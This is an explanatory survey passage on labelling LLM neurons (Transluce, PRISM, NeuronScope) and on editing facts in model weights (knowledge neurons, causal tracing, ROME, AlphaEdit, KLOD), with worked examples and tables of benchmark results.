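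They began by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 random neurons. They scored every candidate with the simulator, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had trained to predict activations on a scale from 0 to 10. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring labels, had the trained version write 25 candidates for each neuron in the model being labelled, and kept the candidate with the highest score as the label. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

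Trying many candidate labels for a neuron can make a large difference. Neuron 8,883 in layer 31 was most active on a mixed set of texts, including a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report, and sentences in Russian and Italian. The candidate label "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and another about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The best label, which described the neuron as firing on fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The neuron was fairly simple, but a labeller with only one attempt could easily have made it look impossible to explain.

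Choi and colleagues also wrote separate labels for positive and negative activations, which both occur in Llama because its MLP blocks are gated. One neuron activated most positively on texts about the eastern Sierra and beers from the East Coast, and most negatively on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. It therefore adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Deleting the vector would remove both effects, but OpenAI's method, which set negative activations to zero, would have labelled only one of them.

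To compare the automatic labels with human ones, one of the researchers spent six hours labelling 100 random neurons. The researcher saw the same kind of examples as the trained labeller and could revise a label after seeing its score. The automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. When Choi and colleagues replaced their trained simulator with a larger Llama model that was only prompted for the task, the same labels scored 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic labels scored higher with both simulators, but only by 0.06 and 0.04, while changing the simulator lowered the scores by more than 0.2.

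It is hard to say how much better Transluce's labels are than GPT-4's. In many layers their most common score was around 0.5 or higher, whereas GPT-4's labels averaged 0.15, but Transluce labelled a different model, using different texts and a different simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that the simulator may have learned to draw conclusions from labels that a person would not. Their scoring texts were also less balanced, with 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones, compared with five of each in OpenAI's published scores. So a high score is still weak evidence that a label fits moderate activations, and Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the neurons with the most influence on an answer were active at levels below those their labels describe.

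The labeller causes only part of the remaining error. The automatic labels tended to score poorly on the same neurons as the human labels did. Additional attempts also improved the scores less and less, towards a ceiling. When Choi and colleagues used the labels, they found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. A single label can cover such a neuron only if it is so broad that it predicts very little.

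### Several labels for one neuron

An obvious response is to give a neuron more than one label, and Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each neuron five in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They run web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model, compute a neuron's average activation over each text, and sample 1,000 texts from the 1 per cent with the highest averages. Another model converts each sampled text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a clustering algorithm sorts the texts by content into five groups. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group from the 20 texts in it that activate the neuron most, with the tokens that have the highest activations marked.

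To score a label, they ask Gemini to write ten texts that fit it, then compare the neuron's average activation on these with that on 1,000 random texts. The score is the AUC, the probability that a text written for the label activates the neuron more than a random text does. An uninformative label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

One of their examples is neuron 3,815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. Three of its labels were:

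| Label | Average activation in the group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Personal experiences or opinions | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Indefinite articles before nouns for events, times, groups, places and objects | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts, but the evidence is also compatible with just one. Texts about time periods contain phrases like "a week" and "an hour", and people often use "a" and "an" when they describe their experiences. A neuron that fired only on indefinite articles might therefore have a high average activation on all three kinds of text. The algorithm would sort those texts by topic, and Gemini would describe a different theme for each group. To decide between the two explanations, one would have to check whether the neuron also fires on other words in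 the texts about experiences and quantities.

The method always produces five labels, even for a neuron with one meaning, so Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the labels are to each other. The average similarity was 0.38 for a GPT-2 XL neuron with varied labels, and much higher for a learned feature of a Gemma model whose labels were all about time. Seven people wrote their own labels for the same groups of text and rated the similarity of their labels for the GPT-2 XL neuron at 0.40. Human and automatic ratings also agreed fairly well on the other units, but the comparison covered only eight units in all.

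*NeuronScope*, published in January 2026, describes a system that groups statements about a neuron, rather than grouping texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes long draft descriptions from the top-activating texts, with instructions to keep every plausible pattern. It then splits the drafts into statements with one condition each. A clustering algorithm groups similar statements, and the system picks the most central one from each group. GPT-4o then tries to improve each chosen statement in up to five rounds. In each round, it proposes eight new versions, and the system keeps the one that best helps a trained simulator predict the neuron's activations.

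For neuron 8,893 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the drafts mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", the beginnings of lines of code, and code that was faulty or unfinished. GPT-4o split them into 16 statements, and the system ended up with six labels:

- isolated symbols such as "#", or oddly placed or empty curly brackets, in code
- the plus sign, especially where it marks added lines in a record of code changes
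- the "#" that starts a comment in Python code
- code with errors
- unfinished fragments of code
- the first character of a line that starts a comment

All six items in the list are about code, and three could describe the same "#" at the start of a line. None mentions calculation, although according to one of the drafts the neuron fires strongly on it. The list may therefore include one meaning several times and omit another.

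Several labels for one neuron can also conflict, as they do for neuron 12,085 in the same layer. Transluce's method gave it one label: eight American towns, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often with a university or a state just before the name. NeuronScope gave it three: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any populated places in the world. These are a narrow, a medium and a broad guess at what looks like one meaning. The neuron should fire on "Paris" in any context if the broad label is right, but should not if the narrow one is, so an editor would learn more from Transluce's single label.

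The evaluation covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models, 2,400 neurons in total. The only scored baseline was the system itself without the final rounds of improvement. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

| Model | Labels per neuron | Score before improvement | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
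| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The improvement step raised the correlation by between 0.05 and 0.10 in every layer. Part of this gain may come from choosing the highest-scoring of up to 40 versions, because the scores are noisy. Choi and colleagues measured this effect for their own labels, each the best of 25, and found that scores on fresh texts differed from the original scores by 0.04 on average and were often lower. The experiment does not test whether several labels predict a neuron better than one, because both versions of the system use the same number of labels. The comparison with Transluce's method consists only of example labels for a handful of neurons, without scores.

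Neither study reports what share of neurons is polysemantic. An average of 4.9 labels suggests that most of the Llama neurons have several, but some of those labels overlap, and neurons that fire unusually often may have more meanings than others. Haider and colleagues come closer to a figure, calling a unit polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent most active units for more than one concept. In GPT-2, over 60 per cent of the top units for positive film reviews were also top units for negative ones, compared with the 30 per cent expected if the two sets were unrelated. But this definition also counts units that are strongly active on all text, and positive and negative reviews have a lot in common.

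### How far to trust the scores

Kopf and colleagues do compare labels from different methods. They tested 60 neurons or learned features from each model, 20 from each of three layers. For the neurons of GPT-2 XL, they report an AUC of 0.85 for their own labels and 0.64 for GPT-4's. The 0.85 is the score of the best of the five labels for each neuron, however, while GPT-4 wrote only one. Their supplementary experiments make a fairer comparison possible:

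| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC of the best label | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five labels from PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One label from PRISM | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five PRISM labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One label from GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labels taken from other neurons are a sanity check. They describe the wrong neuron, so their average score is close to chance. But the best of five wrong labels reaches 0.65, slightly more than GPT-4's label for the right neuron. Picking the best one afterwards therefore adds about 0.13 to the score for wrong labels. PRISM's five labels clearly beat five wrong ones, so they contain information. If PRISM writes only one label, its lead over GPT-4 shrinks to 0.11, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap.

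PRISM's five labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUC of 0.52, hardly better than chance, although the best of the five reached 0.71. Someone editing weights doesn't know in advance which label is best, so they would need to run this kind of test on every neuron before using its labels.

The score also depends on which model writes the test texts. When Qwen3 32B wrote them instead of Gemini, the AUC of the best PRISM label on GPT-2 XL fell from 0.85 to 0.58, with a confidence interval that includes chance. When two other models wrote them, the AUC was 0.61 and 0.71. PRISM's labels still scored higher than GPT-4's each time, which Kopf and colleagues take as evidence that the ranking is robust. But the size of the drop suggests that the score reflects the test texts about as much as the labels. Gemini may have an advantage because it also wrote the labels and might interpret its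 own wording better than another model would.

An AUC of this kind can also be high when a label is incomplete. In the earlier example, a neuron fires on dogs and cats but has the label "dog". Pictures of dogs activate it more than almost any random picture does, so the AUC is close to 1 even though the label leaves out cats. Similarly, five labels can all score well while the neuron has a sixth meaning that none of them covers. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of groups cannot guarantee a complete list.

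Oikarinen, Yan and Weng looked for such blind spots in the 2025 paper that supplied the pictures of dogs and cats. They proposed two simple checks that make large changes to the record of which inputs contain a concept. These changes should alter a useful metric's score, but the scores from many common metrics hardly moved. Someone who relies on a label for editing should therefore ask which errors would have changed its score.

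Few of these scores cover the whole range of a neuron's activations. Transluce's are based mostly on the highest activations, and NeuronScope also starts from top-activating texts. Kopf and colleagues also wrote labels from lower parts of the range. Labels based on the top quarter of texts did as well as those based on the top 1 per cent. Labels from the other three quarters had average AUCs of 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.52 for labels taken from other neurons. Some of the drop is inevitable, because a text that activates a neuron moderately may not activate it more than random text does. Even so, the result is no evidence that labels can describe what a neuron does at its most common activation levels.

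### Labels for what a neuron writes

The labels so far all describe the inputs a neuron responds to. Editing the output vector changes what the neuron adds to the running state, which can be about something else. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a description meant for steering should therefore be based on outputs. The same reasoning applies to a description meant for editing.

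Their main example is a neuron that is active on phrases about bidding and promotes words about warfare. Neither half of this label is enough. Someone who wanted the model to use less military language would miss the neuron if they searched for input labels about war. Deleting it to change how the model talks about auctions might also unexpectedly remove words about conflict from those passages. Together, the two halves suggest that the neuron is related to competition, which isn't stated in either half.

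One way to find out what a neuron promotes uses only the weights. Let uₜ be the stored vector with which the model compares the final running state to score token t. If nothing in between interferes, neuron i changes the score of token t by roughly

aᵢ(x) · (dᵢ·uₜ)

where dᵢ is the neuron's output vector. The tokens with the largest dᵢ·uₜ are the ones it promotes most, and a language model can summarise them in a label. This is called vocabulary projection. It is cheap, because it doesn't require running any text through the model.

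According to the formula, a neuron that promotes certain tokens when aᵢ(x) is positive suppresses them when aᵢ(x) is negative. For the neuron with the East and West Coast labels, the same list of tokens would describe what it promotes in one context and suppresses in the other.

Vocabulary projection ignores everything that happens between the neuron and the final comparison. This is a reasonable simplification for neurons in the last few layers, but a neuron in an early layer may mainly influence other neurons, and the tokens closest to its output vector may then be meaningless. Another method, token change, sets the neuron to a high activation while the model runs and records which tokens become more probable. This includes the neuron's effects on later layers, but it requires running the model, and the result may depend on the prompts and on how strongly the neuron is activated.

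Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions predict which inputs activate a unit and whether they predict what the unit does to the output. Combinations of the two output methods with the usual labels from top-activating texts did best on both tests. Descriptions based on outputs were often more abstract versions of those based on inputs, so for many units the two kinds of label are at least about the same subject.

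The combined descriptions are still not very precise. When Kopf and colleagues tested them on their 60 Llama neurons, the AUC was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.64. This test measures only whether the description predicts the neuron's activations, not how well it captures the neuron's effects. Someone editing weights needs the output half of the label to know what an edit will remove, and the input half to know where.

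### Suppressing part of a neuron's range

If a neuron's meanings occur at different strengths, an intervention could use the strength to tell them apart. Haider and colleagues' rule, described earlier, does this for the coordinates of a layer's hidden state. If a unit's activations on a concept have the average μ and the standard deviation σ, the range runs from

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

They found that the activations for a given concept roughly follow a bell curve, so the range should contain nearly 99 per cent of them. The intervention sets activations inside the range to zero.

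The models had to classify texts by topic, and the aim was to make them fail on one topic and still succeed on the others. Haider and colleagues intervened on 30 per cent of the units in the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, and on 50 per cent in GPT-2. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Model and texts | Target topic, whole unit | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole unit | Other topics, range only |
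|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopaedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

Limiting the intervention to the range removed the target topic about as well as setting the whole units to zero, and did less damage elsewhere. The reduction in damage was as much as 25 points for Llama and 14 for GPT-2 in these detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 14 for Llama. General language ability also suffered less. In the Llama experiment on news, perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the limited intervention and to 12.8 when the whole units were set to zero.

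Still, Llama lost about half of its accuracy on the other news topics. Even a fairly clear separation between two concepts may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose a unit's activations for concepts A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are 2σ apart. The curves overlap by only about a third. But A's range extends to 2.5σ above A's average, which is 0.5σ above B's average, so it also contains about 69 per cent of B's activations. To keep that share to 5 per cent, the averages would have to be more than 4σ apart.

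Narrowing the range to one standard deviation on either side would cut the share of B's activations inside it to 16 per cent, but would exclude nearly a third of those of A, the target. Topics are rarely this well separated in Llama. When Haider and colleagues compared pairs of news topics on single units, the overlap was more than 75 per cent in 28 per cent of comparisons and below 25 per cent in only 18 per cent.

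MLP neurons might be easier to separate, because many are inactive on most text, or harder, because several weak meanings could have similar activations just above zero. Either way, the rule is a form of steering. In the earlier ReLU example, building a simple threshold into the weights meant overwriting one neuron. Building in a range with a lower and an upper limit would mean overwriting about four.

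### What an editor can do with a full list of meanings

Suppose that someone did produce a complete and accurate list of a neuron's meanings. The editor could then estimate the side effects of an edit in advance. If meaning m occurs on a share pₘ of all tokens, with an average activation of size aₘ, then replacing the output vector d with d′ changes the running state by an average of

(p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) × length of (d′ − d)

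per token of text. Each term is the contribution of one meaning. The editor can compare the term for the intended meaning with the others, and look for a different neuron if the others dominate. The list also says what to test after the edit. For the neuron with the eight American towns, a test of locality should include questions about the universities there as well as random prompts, which would hardly ever mention them.

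The formula depends on how often each meaning occurs and how strongly it activates the neuron, so a list of words isn't enough to apply it. Kopf and colleagues give average activations for some of their groups, but not how common each kind of text is. If the three labels for neuron 3,815 stand for three meanings, an edit aimed at personal opinions would change the running state about 1.8 times as much on the texts about indefinite articles as on those about personal opinions (0.75 compared with 0.42). An editor who knew this would probably not edit this neuron.

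All of a neuron's meanings share one output vector, so changing that vector for one meaning also affects the others. Accurate labels for every meaning can help an editor anticipate these side effects, but they don't provide a separate vector to edit for each meaning.

Changing the neuron's reading weights might avoid this problem. If the running state on texts about A contains a direction that is absent on texts about B, the editor could change the reading weights so that the neuron no longer responds to that direction. The neuron would then stop firing on A and continue to fire on B. But the editor can't get the direction from a label in words. They would have to measure it from the model's activations on examples of A and B, and check that no other meaning depends on it.

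## Editing facts at neurons and layers said to store them

To change a single fact, an editor needs to know which neurons or layers the model's answer depends on. Experiments can measure this directly, without labelling any neurons. Much of the research on model editing has taken this approach, using facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" because it is easy to check whether the answer has changed.

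### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind such facts in a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 MLP neurons in each. They gave the model a sentence with the answer left blank and asked how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer. Let a be the neuron's normal activation, and P(z) the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets that activation to z. The neuron's attribution score is

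Attr = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Calculated exactly, it equals P(a) − P(0), which is the probability the right answer loses if the neuron is ablated. The score is therefore a measure of cause.

Some high-scoring neurons respond to the prompt's wording rather than the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in several ways, nearly nine on average, and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of the versions. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five, so although the method can find the most important neurons for a fact, it can't show that the fact depends on only four.

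Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. So some of the neurons linked to "Dublin" seem to be linked to capitals in general.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also selected neurons by how strongly they fired on the prompts. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent, so a neuron can fire strongly on a fact and contribute almost nothing to the answer. Some drop is expected with knowledge neurons, because the method picks neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Even after a 29 per cent drop, an answer that started with a probability of 0.50 would still have about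 0.36, and might well remain the model's first choice.

Sentences from the web provided a more independent test. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on one that recommended Dublin to tourists. Across all facts, the average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the subject.

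Dai and colleagues then edited the weights. For each knowledge neuron, they subtracted BERT's stored vector for the old answer from the output vector and added eight times the vector for the new one:

dᵢ′ = dᵢ − e_old + 8·e_new

They tried this on ten facts for each of 34 relations, leaving out neurons shared by many facts of the same relation. The model's answer changed in 48.5 per cent of cases, but only 34.4 per cent of cases produced the intended answer. In about one case in seven, the model switched to an answer that was neither the old one nor the intended one. The same edit on random neurons never produced the intended answer, so the chosen neurons clearly mattered.

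They had more success weakening a whole relation. For each of four relations that could reveal personal information, they set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled perplexity, from 1,450 to 2,996, and raised it by only 1 per cent on other relations. For places of work, perplexity rose by 141 per cent, and by 10 per cent on other relations. The model became worse at predicting the information, but these figures do not establish that the information was gone.

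### The same method finds neurons for grammar

The idea that a few neurons store a fact became known as the knowledge neuron thesis. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it by applying the same method to grammar rather than to facts about the world. English speakers say "this horse" but "these horses", and BERT has to choose the right word to fill a blank before the noun. The method traced this choice to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular one for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this".

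Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely. It also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, though Niu and colleagues had not used those words in the search. The label "plural" does not fit the neuron exactly, because the intervention also made "scattered" less likely, and that word is more common before plural nouns but also correct before singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons carry patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns only resemble the categories of grammar or of factual knowledge.

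The interventions also rarely changed BERT's grammatical choices. The probabilities moved in the expected direction, but at most 5.2 per cent of the choices flipped. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

A model could store grammar and facts in the same way, so finding grammar neurons does not by itself show that the neurons said to store facts do something else. The dispute is also partly about what counts as knowledge. The low success rates matter more to someone editing a model's weights. Both studies found neurons that influence an answer, but the rest of the model usually determined what the answer was.

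### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for larger units than neurons. Their method, causal tracing, finds the layers and tokens at which a model like GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact. It involves running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the experimenter records its internal states.
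2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter puts back the clean state at one token and layer.

The tracing effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring a single clean state brings back the right answer, that state must carry much of the information the noise destroyed.

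Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. The importance of this early position was a new finding, whereas the states just before the answer were expected to matter. Most of the effect at the early position came from MLP blocks, which peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up the subject's properties at the last token of the name, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the sentence.

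A fact's traced location is less exact than it sounds. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that experimenters usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, for example ten, so the result applies to a group of layers. The result can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with one prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. These are single examples, but they raise the question of which layer to edit if the fact should change in every wording. Niu and colleagues also found that many traces of individual facts did not show the division of work between MLP blocks and attention.

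### How ROME writes a new fact

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes the second weight matrix, W₂, of one MLP block in the middle of the model. If k is the list of activations of all the block's neurons on one token, the block's output is W₂k plus a constant. ROME treats k as a single key and W₂k as its value, whereas the older key-value view of MLP blocks gave each neuron its own key and value.

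An edit begins with finding the key and the new value. The key k* is the list of activations at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before it. The new value v* comes from a search for an output that would make the model give the new answer. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. ROME then changes the weights to

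W₂′ = W₂ + (v* − W₂k*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)·k*)

C is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons is active together on ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. The formula gives the weight change that makes k* produce exactly v* while changing the block's outputs on that text as little as possible, measured by squared error.

Suppose a block has two neurons and two output numbers, the first favouring the answer "Seattle" and the second "Paris". The neurons have the output vectors (4, 0) and (0, 1). The name "Space Needle" activates both neurons at strength 1, so k* is (1, 1) and the output is (4, 1), which favours Seattle. The edit should produce v* = (0, 5), so the output has to change by (−4, 4).

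On ordinary text the two neurons are never active together, and the average squared activation is 1 for the first neuron and 3 for the second. C therefore has 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C⁻¹k* is (1, 1/3). Dividing by (C⁻¹k*)·k* = 4/3 gives (3/4, 1/4). Three quarters of the change is added to the first neuron's output vector, which becomes (1, 3), and one quarter to the second's, which becomes (−1, 2).

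| Active neurons | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Both (the Space Needle) | (4, 1) | (0, 5) |
| Only the first | (4, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Only the second | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The edit works for the Space Needle, but it also turns "Seattle" into "Paris" for anything that activates only the first neuron. The formula puts most of the change on this neuron because ordinary text activates it less. Splitting the change equally would have raised the average squared disturbance by a third, from 24 to 32.

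In general, the edit changes the block's output on a token with activations k by

(v* − W₂k*) × (C⁻¹k*)·k / ((C⁻¹k*)·k*)

The first factor is always the same vector. The second is a single number, which is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for everything else. ROME therefore builds a conditional steering vector into the weights, as an edit to a single output vector does, but the condition is a weighted sum of the activations of all 6,400 neurons in the layer instead of one neuron's activation. Such a sum can separate two subjects that share many active neurons. The editor doesn't have to know what any of the neurons respond to, so ROME uses no labels.

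Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they wrote for the test. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the new answer became more probable than the old one. The third gives the share of similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, for which the correct answer remained more probable than the new one.

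| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrasings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons achieved little more than leaving the model alone. Fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) had high edit success but poor generality or locality. ROME did well on all three. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in various wordings and described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. However, 15 volunteers who compared texts from the edited models found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from limited fine-tuning. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads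 the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

### Whether it helps to know where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues noticed that ROME worked best at about the layers where causal tracing had found the largest effects, and took this as confirmation that they had located the facts. They had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether the pattern also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, an edit to layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

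They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. For many of the facts, the tracing effect was largest outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They edited each fact separately at nine layers between 1 and 28 and gave each edit a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, because the rise is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8.

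At layer 6, ROME's standard choice for this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in the rewrite score one could predict from different pieces of information:

| Information | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
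| Which layer the edit changed | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

If someone already knew which layer the edit had changed, the tracing result for the fact added 0.1 percentage points.

These numbers overstate the layer's importance. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, and tracing had little variation to predict among the other layers. Tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 points. It added only about 3 points even on a task they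 had designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the model had to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact while it processes a sentence, but not where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," because the running state adds up the contributions of all layers, and a strong enough signal from one layer can outweigh what five or ten others have contributed.

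Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. If so, the traced location of a particular fact should be of little use in choosing a layer to edit. Tracing still helped by drawing attention to MLP blocks and to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average. Niu and colleagues also object to the broader conclusion that understanding a model may not help to change it. They think a fuller account that includes attention would help. In some later studies, the choice of location did improve the edit.

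Researchers often support a claim that a component stores a concept by changing it and observing the expected behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests this reasoning on 16 attention heads, the parallel units inside attention blocks, which earlier work had linked to truthfulness. With a simple steering method, these heads worked much better than 16 random ones. When the experimenters searched for the best possible intervention in each case, the random heads were often just as effective, so the apparent advantage of the chosen heads came from a poor intervention. The experiment used steering, but a successful weight edit is also doubtful evidence of where a fact is stored, since ROME can change a fact at almost any layer.

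### Related facts that stay the same

If a model is edited to say that Ottawa is no longer the capital of Canada, its answers to related questions should change too. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. In an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, cited by Niu and colleagues, one edit changed the university attended by the software engineer Watts Humphrey from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Edited models gave the new answer to about 90 per cent of rephrased prompts, but got only about 50 per cent of the ripple effects right.

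Niu and colleagues tested two simpler consequences of an edit, reversed facts and synonyms. After a ROME edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that linked "toothache" to a lawyer, it still linked "tooth pain" to a dentist. On larger sets of reversed facts and synonyms, ROME did much worse than on the original prompts, where it succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. Edits to grammar were just as narrow. When they edited the model to follow "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", it still used "are" in sentences about pilots.

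The formula for ROME explains at least part of this. The edit changes the output only on tokens where the activations resemble the key. In "Rome is the capital of", the subject is Rome, and its activations are unlikely to resemble those for Canada, so the edit changes hardly anything. The edit leaves unrelated facts intact for the same reason that it fails on reversed ones. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME treats a fact and its reverse as two separate associations, so changing both takes two edits.

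Watts Humphrey's case is different, because the question about the city contains his name and should activate the key. But the search for v* only has to make one answer to one kind of prompt probable, so it can succeed even if the model doesn't draw the right conclusions from that answer.

### Damage from one edit and from thousands

Although ROME limits the disturbance to other text on average, a single edit can still ruin the model. Benz and colleagues found that an edit moving China to Antarctica made GPT-2 XL's perplexity 50 times higher. Two other absurd edits, one placing Sri Lanka south of Australia and one making Paris the capital of Germany, did no such harm. Earlier studies had found that the dangerous edits are those whose subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. ROME's formula divides by (C⁻¹k*)·k*, so the change to the weights becomes very large when this number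 is very small. For the China edit, it differed from its usual range by a factor of about a thousand.

Damage also builds up when an editor makes one edit after another. Each edit disturbs other outputs a little, and the next edit starts from the disturbed model. AlphaEdit, a method that Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent this by restricting the direction of the change. Let K₀ be a matrix of activation lists from text the editor wants to protect. AlphaEdit only allows changes ΔW for which

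ΔW·K₀ = 0

The change to the weights has to stay within the null space of the protected activations. The model's outputs on the protected text then stay the same, however large the change is.

In the example with two neurons, suppose the protected text activates only the second. AlphaEdit would leave the second output vector at (0, 1) and put the whole change on the first, which would become (0, 4). The Space Needle would still give (0, 5), and the output for the protected text would not change. But any text that activates only the first neuron would now get the full change instead of three quarters of it. In a real model, ordinary text uses almost every direction to some extent, so AlphaEdit has to treat rarely used directions as unused, and the protection is only approximate.

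*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) tested several editing methods on 3,000 edits from CounterFact. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Locality is the share of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts that editing left unchanged, and general ability is the average score on five tests, including mathematics, general knowledge and translation.

| Method | Edit success | Generality | Locality | General ability |
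|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning (LocFT-BF) | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

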